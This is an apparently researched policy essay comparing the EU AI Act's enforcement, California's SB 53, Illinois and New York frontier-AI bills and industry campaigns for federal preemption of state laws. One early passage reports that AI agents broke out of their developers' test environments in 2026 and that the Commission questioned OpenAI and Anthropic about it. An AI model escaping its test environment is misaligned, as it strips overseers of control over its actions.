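Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. It can do all this before a model has harmed anyone, which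 is the kind of enforcement Anthropic had asked California to limit.

It is less certain whether the AI Office can use these powers well. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In late August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release, and asked more than 30 other companies about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

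On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had broken out of their test environments that summer. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The reporting duty had not given the Commission complete information, though it did give it the right to ask for more.

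The Act may not cover these incidents. It generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and some experts think that exemption applies here, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act can apply when a model escapes and affects the EU market. In an open letter in November, several civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to go beyond requests for information if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. The letter, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Voluntary commitments share this weakness with the EU's binding rules.

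### Whether self-regulation replaced the law

In 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace much of the proposed law for general-purpose models with self-regulation, but failed. Supporters of lighter rules did soften the Act, most clearly by keeping compulsory audits out of it. There is little sign that developers' promises were the reason. OpenAI came closest to arguing that voluntary measures were enough, but only as part of a paper on how the Act should classify general-purpose systems.

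Developers' voluntary practices had more influence on what the law requires in detail. According to CSIS, researchers at Oxford compared several companies' safety frameworks with the code's safety chapter and found that the frameworks largely agreed with it. The code in turn affects how officials read the Act. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Virkkunen told journalists in November that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test those models, but on CSIS's reading, that requirement is only in the code. If the Commission's view prevails, the voluntary code will have made the law stricter than its text, even for Meta, which refused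 to sign the code.

Concern about competitiveness did more than voluntary commitments to weaken or delay the European rules. It was central to the joint French, German and Italian proposal, the companies' 2025 letter and the politics of the Omnibus. A government that fears losing its AI companies has a reason to want lighter rules even if no developer has published a safety framework. Codes of conduct still helped the three governments oppose Parliament's rules by giving them an alternative to offer.

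## The argument that existing commitments should count as compliance

In the EU, a developer can use an approved code of practice as evidence that it obeys the AI Act. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California for a more generous arrangement. The state Assembly was then considering SB 53, which would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The bill was Wiener's narrower successor to the one Newsom had vetoed.

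In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer urged Newsom on 11 August to have California "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" once they had either signed a parallel framework such as the EU code or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. Lehane didn't name SB 53, but he wrote that the EU code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering.

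OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the code, and it already had an agreement to let the federal government test its models, so it would have qualified almost at once on either ground. Of its main American rivals, only Meta refused to sign any of the code, so it would have been almost the only large American developer with anything further to do under California's law. Lehane also wanted the state to exempt smaller developers, arguing that larger companies could better afford compliance. If Newsom had accepted both requests, hardly any company would have had new duties.

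### Three instruments compared

Lehane assumes in his request that the EU code and a CAISI agreement deal with the same risks as a state law, and they do overlap. SB 53 concerns incidents in which a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The EU code's safety chapter also covers extreme dangers. CAISI tests what Lehane called "national security-related capabilities", a description that fits weapons and cyberattacks better than loss of control.

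But laws about the same risk can require different things. A landlord who has to install a smoke alarm can't comply by installing a sprinkler, even though both protect against fire. SB 53 mainly requires developers to tell the public and the state what they are doing. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), a press report, points out that California makes companies publish their safety plans, while the EU has them send the plans privately to governments.

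In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave the government access to models before and after release. Its parent agency, NIST, announced the agreements in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as "non-legally binding agreements". The table compares these agreements and the EU code with the enacted text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

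| | EU code | CAISI agreement | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Safety documents go to the regulator; publication largely optional | Results need not be public | Developer publishes its framework and a report on each new model, with redactions |
| Incident reporting | To the EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Not its purpose | To the state within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
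| Whistleblower protection | Comes from general EU law, which the AI Act applies to breaches of the Act | Not its purpose | No retaliation against safety staff; anonymous internal channel at the largest developers |
| Enforcement | Orders and fines under the AI Act since August 2026 | None under the 2024 memoranda | Up to $1 million per violation, in a suit by the attorney general |
| Freedom to withdraw | Developer can do without the code, but not escape the Act | No legal duty to continue under the 2024 memoranda | None, though a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons |

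The EU has much stronger enforcement than California. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine under the AI Act would be $600 million. A developer already facing that may not change its behaviour much over another $1 million from California. California requires more disclosure and more protection for whistleblowers. That protection matters most when a company's published account is wrong. EU whistleblower law was written for European workers, and it is unclear how much it would help an engineer in San Francisco.

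A CAISI agreement does not substitute for SB 53 on any of the five points, and it can change without California's consent. CAISI has renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Under Lehane's proposal, a developer would apparently have stayed compliant with state law under any new terms that still amounted to a safety agreement.

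### Signing and complying

Lehane asked California to act on a signature. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, an essay published online soon afterwards, objects that this is substitution, although OpenAI called it harmonisation. To harmonise two sets of rules, a government aligns the definitions and cuts repeated paperwork but keeps its own power to enforce. Under substitution, it gives that power up. (The essay is a poor guide to the letter itself, because it presents as quotations several passages that Lehane didn't write. The distinction doesn't depend on them.)

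The EU doesn't treat a signature as compliance, and the Commission can still take action against a company that signs the code and then ignores it. In California, signing alone would have counted as compliance. SB 53 was in force by early 2026, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August, so for those months a developer that signed the code and did nothing else would have been safe from fines in both places.

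From August 2026, a Californian could reasonably hope that the European Commission would catch such a company. But California can't make the Commission open a case, and European officials have no particular duty to protect Californians. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025) also reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the code it now offered as a model. A company can try to soften a rule and then follow it without hypocrisy, but the lobbying suggests that California should have read the code closely before accepting it in place of its own law.

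### The case for equivalence

Lehane's argument about testing was stronger. He wrote that national bodies could carry out reviews that "a state simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. An official with access to classified research may know which details would help someone build a weapon, while a state employee usually won't. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may also give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then see what a model could do if someone got past its protections. Even *The Safe Harbor Trap* agrees that California shouldn't run its own tests on classified biological threats.

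However, SB 53 requires disclosure by large developers, not testing by the state. A developer must explain how it uses third parties to assess its models, and say how far they were involved each time it releases one. A company tested by CAISI could report that testing. The federal government's expertise is a good reason to want CAISI agreements, but it has little bearing on whether a company should publish its safety plan.

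The better argument for equivalence is that duplicate rules waste effort. OpenAI (2025) counted about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. Most would never pass, but even a few could leave a developer reporting the same incident to several governments, each with its own form, deadline and definition. The people writing those reports might be the ones needed to deal with the incident. An exemption would also encourage cooperation, because a developer reluctant to give CAISI access to its models might agree if that spared it from a state law.

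The EU code is also stricter than SB 53 in some respects, most clearly on outside evaluation, where SB 53 only requires developers to describe their approach. California might therefore have benefited from a deal that accepted compliance with the code if the developer also had to prove that compliance, publish its safety documents and protect whistleblowers, but Lehane's proposal included none of these conditions.

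The duplication argument also has a limit, because a second report takes little extra work when two laws require nearly the same one. If it takes a lot, the second law usually requires something the first did not, so the two requirements aren't equivalent. Legislators can remove much of the repetition without exempting anyone. SB 53, for example, lets a developer include its transparency report in the system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

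### What SB 53 says about federal standards

The enacted law does defer to federal standards, but only for incident reporting. It works like this:

1. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
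2. A developer tells the office that it will comply by following the federal standard.
3. As long as it meets that standard, it has met California's, even if the federal government doesn't require it to send California a report.
4. If it fails to meet the federal standard, it has broken California law.
5. The office must revoke the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

This SB 53 provision allows equivalence but answers the critics' objection to it, because a developer has to meet the federal standard and remains answerable to California if it doesn't. The EU code can't qualify because it isn't federal. An agreement with CAISI probably can't either, because it is not a law, a regulation or, in any ordinary sense, a guidance document. A developer that uses this route still has to publish its framework and protect whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) called the provision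 a "safe harbor" for companies that meet federal standards similar to SB 53's, which makes it sound much broader than it is.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer might use this exception if an agreement with CAISI forbade it to publish something the law requires it to publish, although a non-binding memorandum may not count as a contract.

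OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice praised California for creating "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to NBC News' *California bill regulating top AI companies signed into law*. In his signing message, quoted in Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), Newsom said the state would need to align its rules if the federal government adopted standards that "maintain or exceed" SB 53's protections. His office criticized the federal government the same day for failing to enact comprehensive AI policy.

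It is unclear whether Lehane's letter influenced the final text. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written a month after the letter, lists a dozen ways legislators had narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents. The deference to federal standards is not among them, and the analysis lists OpenAI as neither a supporter nor an opponent. The legislature did reject the premise of his request. It found that major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

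### Protection from lawsuits: Illinois SB 3444

Six months after Lehane's letter, State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in the Illinois General Assembly. Lehane had wanted existing commitments to satisfy a safety law. Under Cunningham's bill, they could also protect a developer from being sued after a catastrophe.

The bill concerned "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A model would have to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by doing something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable for such harm if it

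- did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly
- published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model
- published a transparency report when it released the model.

Developers that were merely careless would therefore be protected. Suppose a company botches a test that any competent rival would have done properly, and its model then helps a terrorist injure 100 people. The victims could not recover damages from the company unless they proved that it had acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill's protection would apply only to disasters that injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in damage, so victims of a smaller attack could still sue for ordinary negligence.

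The Illinois bill also set no minimum standard for the protocol. A developer had to summarise its tests, thresholds and precautions, and say "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, so it could presumably have said that it wouldn't use any. The bill would have protected a developer with a poor protocol as long as the company published and followed it, whereas Anthropic's 2024 proposal would have made the developer share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

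Under the Illinois bill, a developer that had "produced" a similar protocol would have been deemed to meet the conditions if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements or entered a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Read literally, this would have protected a company that wrote a protocol and signed an agreement but never published or followed the protocol, though a court might have rejected that reading. The two routes are nearly the same as those in Lehane's letter, but the bill was stricter about what a federal agreement had to contain. The agreement had to give the agency access to the developer's models for research and testing, and leave it free to release information about its evaluations of models already on the market.

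OpenAI supported the bill, saying the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The argument has some merit. A developer may fear ruinous lawsuits over what a stranger does with its model, and the prospect of protection would give it a reason to write a protocol and follow it. But Illinois could have obtained the same documents without taking anything away from victims by requiring them, as California did in SB 53, which expressly preserves existing legal rights and remedies.

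Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required public plans for safety and child protection. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called SB 3444, OpenAI's preferred bill, a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That is an exaggeration, since the bill would not have protected reckless developers or covered smaller accidents. The legal scholars Munis interviewed were nearly as critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that intent or recklessness is not the usual standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators elsewhere on bills to increase developers' liability, thought it "pretty indefensible" to give near-total protection in return for such a weak requirement.

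The experts did not expect the bill to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows it still in committee on 27 March 2026, with a deadline of 24 April. There is no sign that it became law, and by June the legislature had approved the stricter SB 315.

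## Industry support for federal preemption of state laws in 2025

In August 2025 Lehane asked one state to accept federal agreements in place of its own rules. That March he had proposed to the White House that participating companies be exempt from such rules nationwide.

When Congress preempts state law, it usually replaces it with a federal rule. In 2025 there was no federal statute on frontier AI, and Trump had just revoked Biden's executive order on AI. If Congress had blocked state AI laws that year without passing a law of its own, only general law and developers' promises would have remained.

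### The submissions of March 2025

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what its planned AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March with a list of proposals, the first of which it headed "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate". It suggested a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, which would work as follows:

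1. A company joins on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and gives the government information and access "where appropriate".
2. The Commerce Department runs the partnership, perhaps through a remodelled US AI Safety Institute, and acts as the companies' single "front door" to the government.
3. The government sets up testing facilities, coordinates technical standards, shares classified intelligence about threats and makes it easier for participants to win federal contracts.
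4. Participants receive "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example of such a rule was the vetoed SB 1047.

OpenAI was inconsistent about how much relief it wanted. It first offered the partnership in exchange for relief from "the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in the states, but later asked only for relief from state laws on frontier model security. It also wanted preemption only for companies that took part. Preemption normally depends on the subject of a state law and applies to every company, but OpenAI's plan would have let a developer opt out of a state's safety law by joining a federal programme.

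OpenAI's proposal would have asked little of developers in return. It didn't require participants to pass a test, publish a framework or hold back a dangerous model. Elsewhere in the submission, OpenAI wrote that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be held accountable if they don't, but the proposal doesn't specify who would hold them accountable. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress, so legislators could have added duties for developers. Insurance Journal (2025), reporting the offer, remarked on the "notable absence of federal legislation" on AI.

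In March 2025, OpenAI offered a voluntary partnership as the replacement for state law. This fits the critics' charge better than OpenAI's letter about SB 1047 did, because in that letter Kwon had at least wanted federal regulation to follow. But OpenAI did not claim that the partnership would protect the public as well as SB 1047 would have. It argued mainly that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones and could therefore help China catch up.

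Google also asked for preemption, though it didn't offer the government anything in exchange. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called the regulation of frontier models "properly a federal prerogative". Google wanted a national framework focused on security, with voluntary tests developed by the Commerce Department. It also made a limited case that voluntary disclosure was sufficient. It said officials should encourage model cards and technical reports because these were "already an industry norm", and should oppose compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or help people get around a model's protections.

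In *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), Andreessen Horowitz argued that the federal government must lead in regulating AI models while states police harmful conduct within their borders. The firm opposed burdensome rules on how any developer builds models. It said legislators should instead enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection, and fill any gaps. Because its case rested on laws already in force, the firm did not need to cite voluntary commitments.

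TechNet, the trade group that had opposed SB 1047, combined preemption with voluntary standards most directly. According to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), the group asked for a moratorium on state legislation about frontier models until national standards existed. It also noted that many companies already used a voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, and suggested basing any new regulations on that framework or something similar.

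The table also lists requests from Meta and Anthropic, as reported in PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* and Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

| | Request about state laws | Offered in exchange | Voluntary frameworks or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption of rules on frontier model security, for participants | Information and access for the federal government | Voluntary federal partnership |
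| Google | Preemption of state laws affecting frontier models | Nothing | Voluntary federal tests; model cards as an industry norm |
| Meta | Warned that fragmented rules raise costs and stifle innovation | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic | None reported | None reported | Federal capacity to test models for security risks |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Federal lead on models, with states policing harmful conduct | Nothing; reliance on existing law | None in its summary |
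| TechNet | Moratorium on frontier model laws until national standards exist | Nothing | NIST's voluntary framework as a basis for regulation |

Anthropic's request shows that a developer could want federal testing without asking for relief from state laws. Companies outside the AI industry also wanted preemption. PYMNTS lists Uber and JPMorgan Chase, which use AI in pricing and banking and had no frontier safety framework to defend. Their support suggests that much of the demand for preemption had other causes, such as the cost of following different state rules on hiring or lending.

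### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to the budget bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that singled out AI, with some exceptions. The House passed the bill by one vote. The moratorium would not have required developers to do anything in return, including letting the government test their models, which OpenAI had offered to do in March.

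A plain ban was difficult in the Senate because Republicans were using a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to taxes and spending. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. In the later drafts, a state that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding had to stop enforcing its AI laws. Opponents thought the wording could also endanger a state's share of the programme's original funding of about $42.5 billion.

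Making the moratorium a condition of funding also had a constitutional advantage. Hung (2026), a law-journal article, examines the moratorium under the anti-commandeering doctrine, which bars Congress from giving orders to state governments. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the doctrine also bars Congress from ordering states not to pass a law. Congress can still preempt state law, but only by regulating private parties or giving them rights. A moratorium with no federal rules for developers looks much like an order to the states, though its defenders could argue that it gives companies a right to be free of state regulation. A state can refuse a grant, so a condition on funding is easier to defend, provided the sum isn't so large that the state has no real choice.

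Supporters presented the moratorium as a pause. Michael Richards of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that it would give Congress time to develop a unified federal framework. His colleague Neil Bradley answered people who called it a ban by saying that a time-limited approach would give Congress "breathing room". In making these points, both relied on the cost of complying with different state laws, especially for small businesses, and neither cited safety frameworks.

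Opposition to the moratorium came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against it, and seventeen Republican governors later signed another. Many were defending laws on child safety, deepfakes and other matters that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

In the New York Times on 5 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He thought ten years was far too long for a technology changing so quickly, and feared that the country would end up with neither state laws nor a national policy. He noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies for testing their models, but argued that Congress should still make disclosure a legal duty because the companies might become less willing to disclose their results as models grew more powerful. He was willing to let such a federal standard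 override state laws once it existed.

At the end of June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and performers. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it on 1 July, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

The vote was a clear rejection of the moratorium, as Hung says, but the margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Even Cruz voted to remove the provision, because by then it was bound to lose. In March, OpenAI, Google and TechNet had asked for a moratorium limited to frontier models, which would have threatened fewer popular laws and might have won more support. It would still have covered New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed in June.

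### The defence bill and the executive order

The companies soon tried again. In its July AI Action Plan, the White House called for withholding some federal funds from states with "overly burdensome" AI rules, PYMNTS reported. In August, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) named OpenAI, Meta and Google among the companies pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began funding a political campaign group with a similar aim.

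The next opportunity for supporters of preemption was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 2 December S&P Global (2025) reported that Trump, Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported a moratorium on state and local AI rules, either in that bill or by executive order. Congressional negotiators left the moratorium out of the bill.

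Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. In it, he told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for any BEAD money left over after paying for broadband networks. The Commerce Department and the FTC had until March 2026 to assess state laws, and National Law Review suggested that the task force might use their findings to choose its targets. White House advisers were to draft legislation for Congress.

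None of this repealed a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). OpenAI had made much the same point in a footnote in March. The task force can only ask a court to strike a law down, for instance because it conflicts with an existing federal statute. With no federal statute on frontier AI, the task force has few grounds for challenging a law like California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 as planned.

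The order could still influence legislators who wanted to avoid a lawsuit or keep their funding. Colorado is the most likely example. Its 2024 AI Act covered automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Polis had criticised the original law when he signed it and had called legislators back in August 2025 to revise it, so Colorado would probably have changed the law anyway, though perhaps not as much.

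### What different state laws cost

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. These figures cover every kind of AI regulation and come from a list last updated on 10 July. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act had become law by then, so the predicted patchwork of frontier safety laws did not yet exist.

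Lobbyists usually say that state AI laws hurt small companies most. A coalition seeking temporary preemption wrote in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) that large firms may be able to absorb the costs but startups can't. That is plausible for a law on hiring software, which may apply to a company with ten employees, but it is a poor argument against frontier safety laws such as SB 53, whose main requirements apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

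Cost estimates often do not separate the burden of regulation from that of having many regulators. ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites a European finding that compliance makes up 17.22 per cent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado's original law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. Each figure concerns a single law, so a national law with the same content would presumably cost each company about as much. Supporting preemption on grounds of uniformity requires an estimate of the additional cost of complying with several different laws.

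ITIF's *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) covers privacy rather than AI. It estimates that if all fifty states had privacy laws, businesses would pay over $1 trillion in ten years to comply with those of other states. But the think tank recommended replacing the state laws with a federal one, which Congress has never passed. If Congress had simply blocked state privacy laws in 2018, Californians would have spent the following years with neither a state nor a federal privacy law.

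### CCIA's $600 billion

CCIA published its estimate of the federal savings from preemption on 28 November 2025, while Congress was considering the defence bill. It said the savings would be enough to send every adult citizen a cheque for $2,500. CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive, which is a reason to check its calculation. The calculation is simple to follow and can be compared with the version in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), published six months earlier during the fight over the moratorium.

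| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Increase in AI use due to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on government contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra national output over ten years | $1.2 trillion | About $3.2 trillion |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

CCIA estimates the savings on contracts by multiplying the top two rows. In the November version, a 15 per cent productivity gain and a 20 per cent increase in use give 3 per cent, which CCIA applies to the $1.3 trillion of professional services that the government expects to buy over the decade. CCIA offers no evidence for the 20 per cent. The calculation is also correct only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. If 40 in 100 already use it, a 20 per cent increase adds only eight, and the saving falls from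 $39 billion to about $16 billion.

The tax revenue matters far more. CCIA took an estimate from Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise national output by 1.5 per cent by 2035. It then attributed the entire gain to preemption and assumed that the government would collect 17.3 per cent of it in tax. This implies that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years if states could regulate it. But CCIA itself writes that state laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond 2035, and it reports that workers who use AI are already more productive.

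CCIA could have applied its own 20 per cent figure here too. If preemption raised AI use by 20 per cent and the economic gains grew in proportion, preemption would account for a sixth of those gains, and the additional tax revenue would be about $94 billion. This estimate still depends on the unsupported 20 per cent figure and omits the value of any harm that state laws might prevent.

CCIA's estimate of the total savings from preemption more than doubled between May and November, although CCIA had lowered its estimate of how much AI helps a worker. The total rose because CCIA chose a different forecast of AI's effect on the economy, which does not measure the effect of state laws. The total is a forecast of what AI might be worth to the Treasury and a poor guide to what preemption would save.

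### Interstate effects and federal expertise

The better arguments for a national rule concern the effects of state laws beyond state borders, and they don't depend on a cost estimate. A developer trains a model once and sells it across the country, so a state that regulates how companies develop models affects people who can't vote there. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* criticizes state proposals that would impose significant costs on out-of-state developers, often with unclear benefits within the state. Frazier warned a House committee that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development.

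Courts can already strike down a state law that discriminates against businesses elsewhere or burdens interstate commerce far more than it helps the state, but they are reluctant to do so. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that sets housing standards for pigs whose meat is sold there, although nearly all of the farmers who raise them are in other states. Companies that want protection from California's influence therefore have good reason to ask Congress for it.

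Developers can't easily argue both that California decides for everyone and that they face fifty conflicting regimes. If they all follow the strictest state, they have one set of rules in practice. Disclosure laws in particular seldom conflict, since publishing a safety framework for California doesn't break any law in New York. Developers still face duplicate forms and deadlines, but a state can reduce these, as California did when it allowed for federal standards on incident reports.

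The dangers cross state lines too. If a model helped somebody start an epidemic, people in every state would be at risk, whether or not their state had regulated its developer. This is a good reason for a national safety law, but it is hard to see how it could be a reason for having no safety law at all.

OpenAI and Google were right that the federal government knows more about weapons and cyberattacks than any state, but in 2025 it had no general power to make developers submit models for testing, and blocking state laws would not have given it that power. The partnership OpenAI proposed would at least have given developers a reason to cooperate, because only participants would have been exempt from state regulation. The moratorium would have removed that incentive by exempting every developer.

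### A pause without a federal law

Supporters of a moratorium have a fair point about timing. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said in May 2026 that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Once a state has hired regulators and companies have adapted to its rules, its representatives in Congress will be reluctant to override those rules. CCIA accordingly described the moratorium as "a temporary coordination mechanism", which would give Congress and federal agencies time to write national rules.

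The ten-year moratorium on state regulation would not have required Congress to write federal rules. State laws give developers a reason to want a federal statute, since it is the surest way to get uniform rules. With the moratorium in place, developers would have had much less to gain from a statute, and anyone who opposed regulation altogether would only have needed to keep Congress from acting. The moratorium's supporters may sincerely have wanted a federal law, but they were asking Congress to give up its most effective means of getting the industry to accept one.

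TechNet's proposal risked blocking state laws for longer than the proposed ten-year moratorium. It would have suspended state laws on frontier models until Congress or an agency adopted national standards, and indefinitely if neither did. Amodei's suggestion avoided this problem by preempting state laws only once a federal standard was ready. In 2026, members of Congress began drafting bills that combined preemption with federal duties for developers.

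## Laws that codify existing frameworks: minimum or maximum?

The federal bills of 2026 drew heavily on three state laws, which drew on developers' own safety frameworks. Codifying voluntary practices can raise standards, because the law also binds companies that made no commitments. But it may also limit what anyone can require of the leading companies to what they already do.

### What the three states require

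California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The statute, reproduced as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects for the framework to cover and lets the developer decide what to promise on each. The subjects include the developer's risk thresholds, its precautions, the security of its unreleased model weights and its use of outside assessors.

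The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Smaller companies that have trained a frontier model must also publish a basic report on it and report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers.

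Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a final, amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. As in California, developers write their own frameworks, and the revenue threshold is the same. The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

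New York gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents, compared with 15 days in California, but its law doesn't protect whistleblowers. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office may adopt rules to implement the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so New York may be able to tighten some requirements without a new statute.

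Illinois legislators had approved SB 315 by June 2026. It is similar to the other two laws but also requires developers to have a third party evaluate them. According to CSIS, the evaluators must write a report identifying any failure to comply, and they can face penalties if they neglect their duties. CSIS fears that this could discourage independent researchers from doing evaluations.

### What California added to earlier promises

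The table compares SB 53 with what developers had promised the White House in 2023 and the Seoul summit in 2024.

| Subject | Earlier promise | Duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one (Seoul) | Publish one and follow it |
| Changes to the framework | Publish the reasons (Seoul) | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| New models | Publish reports on what they can do and where they fail (White House) | Publish a report by the time of release; large developers must include their risk assessments |
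| Unreleased weights | Protect them (White House) | Describe the protection in the framework and carry it out |
| Models used inside the company | None | Send the state a confidential summary of the risks, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | Share information about risks (White House) | Report them to the state within 15 days |
| Employees who report dangers | None | No retaliation |
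| A severe risk that the developer can't control | Don't develop or deploy the model (Seoul) | None |

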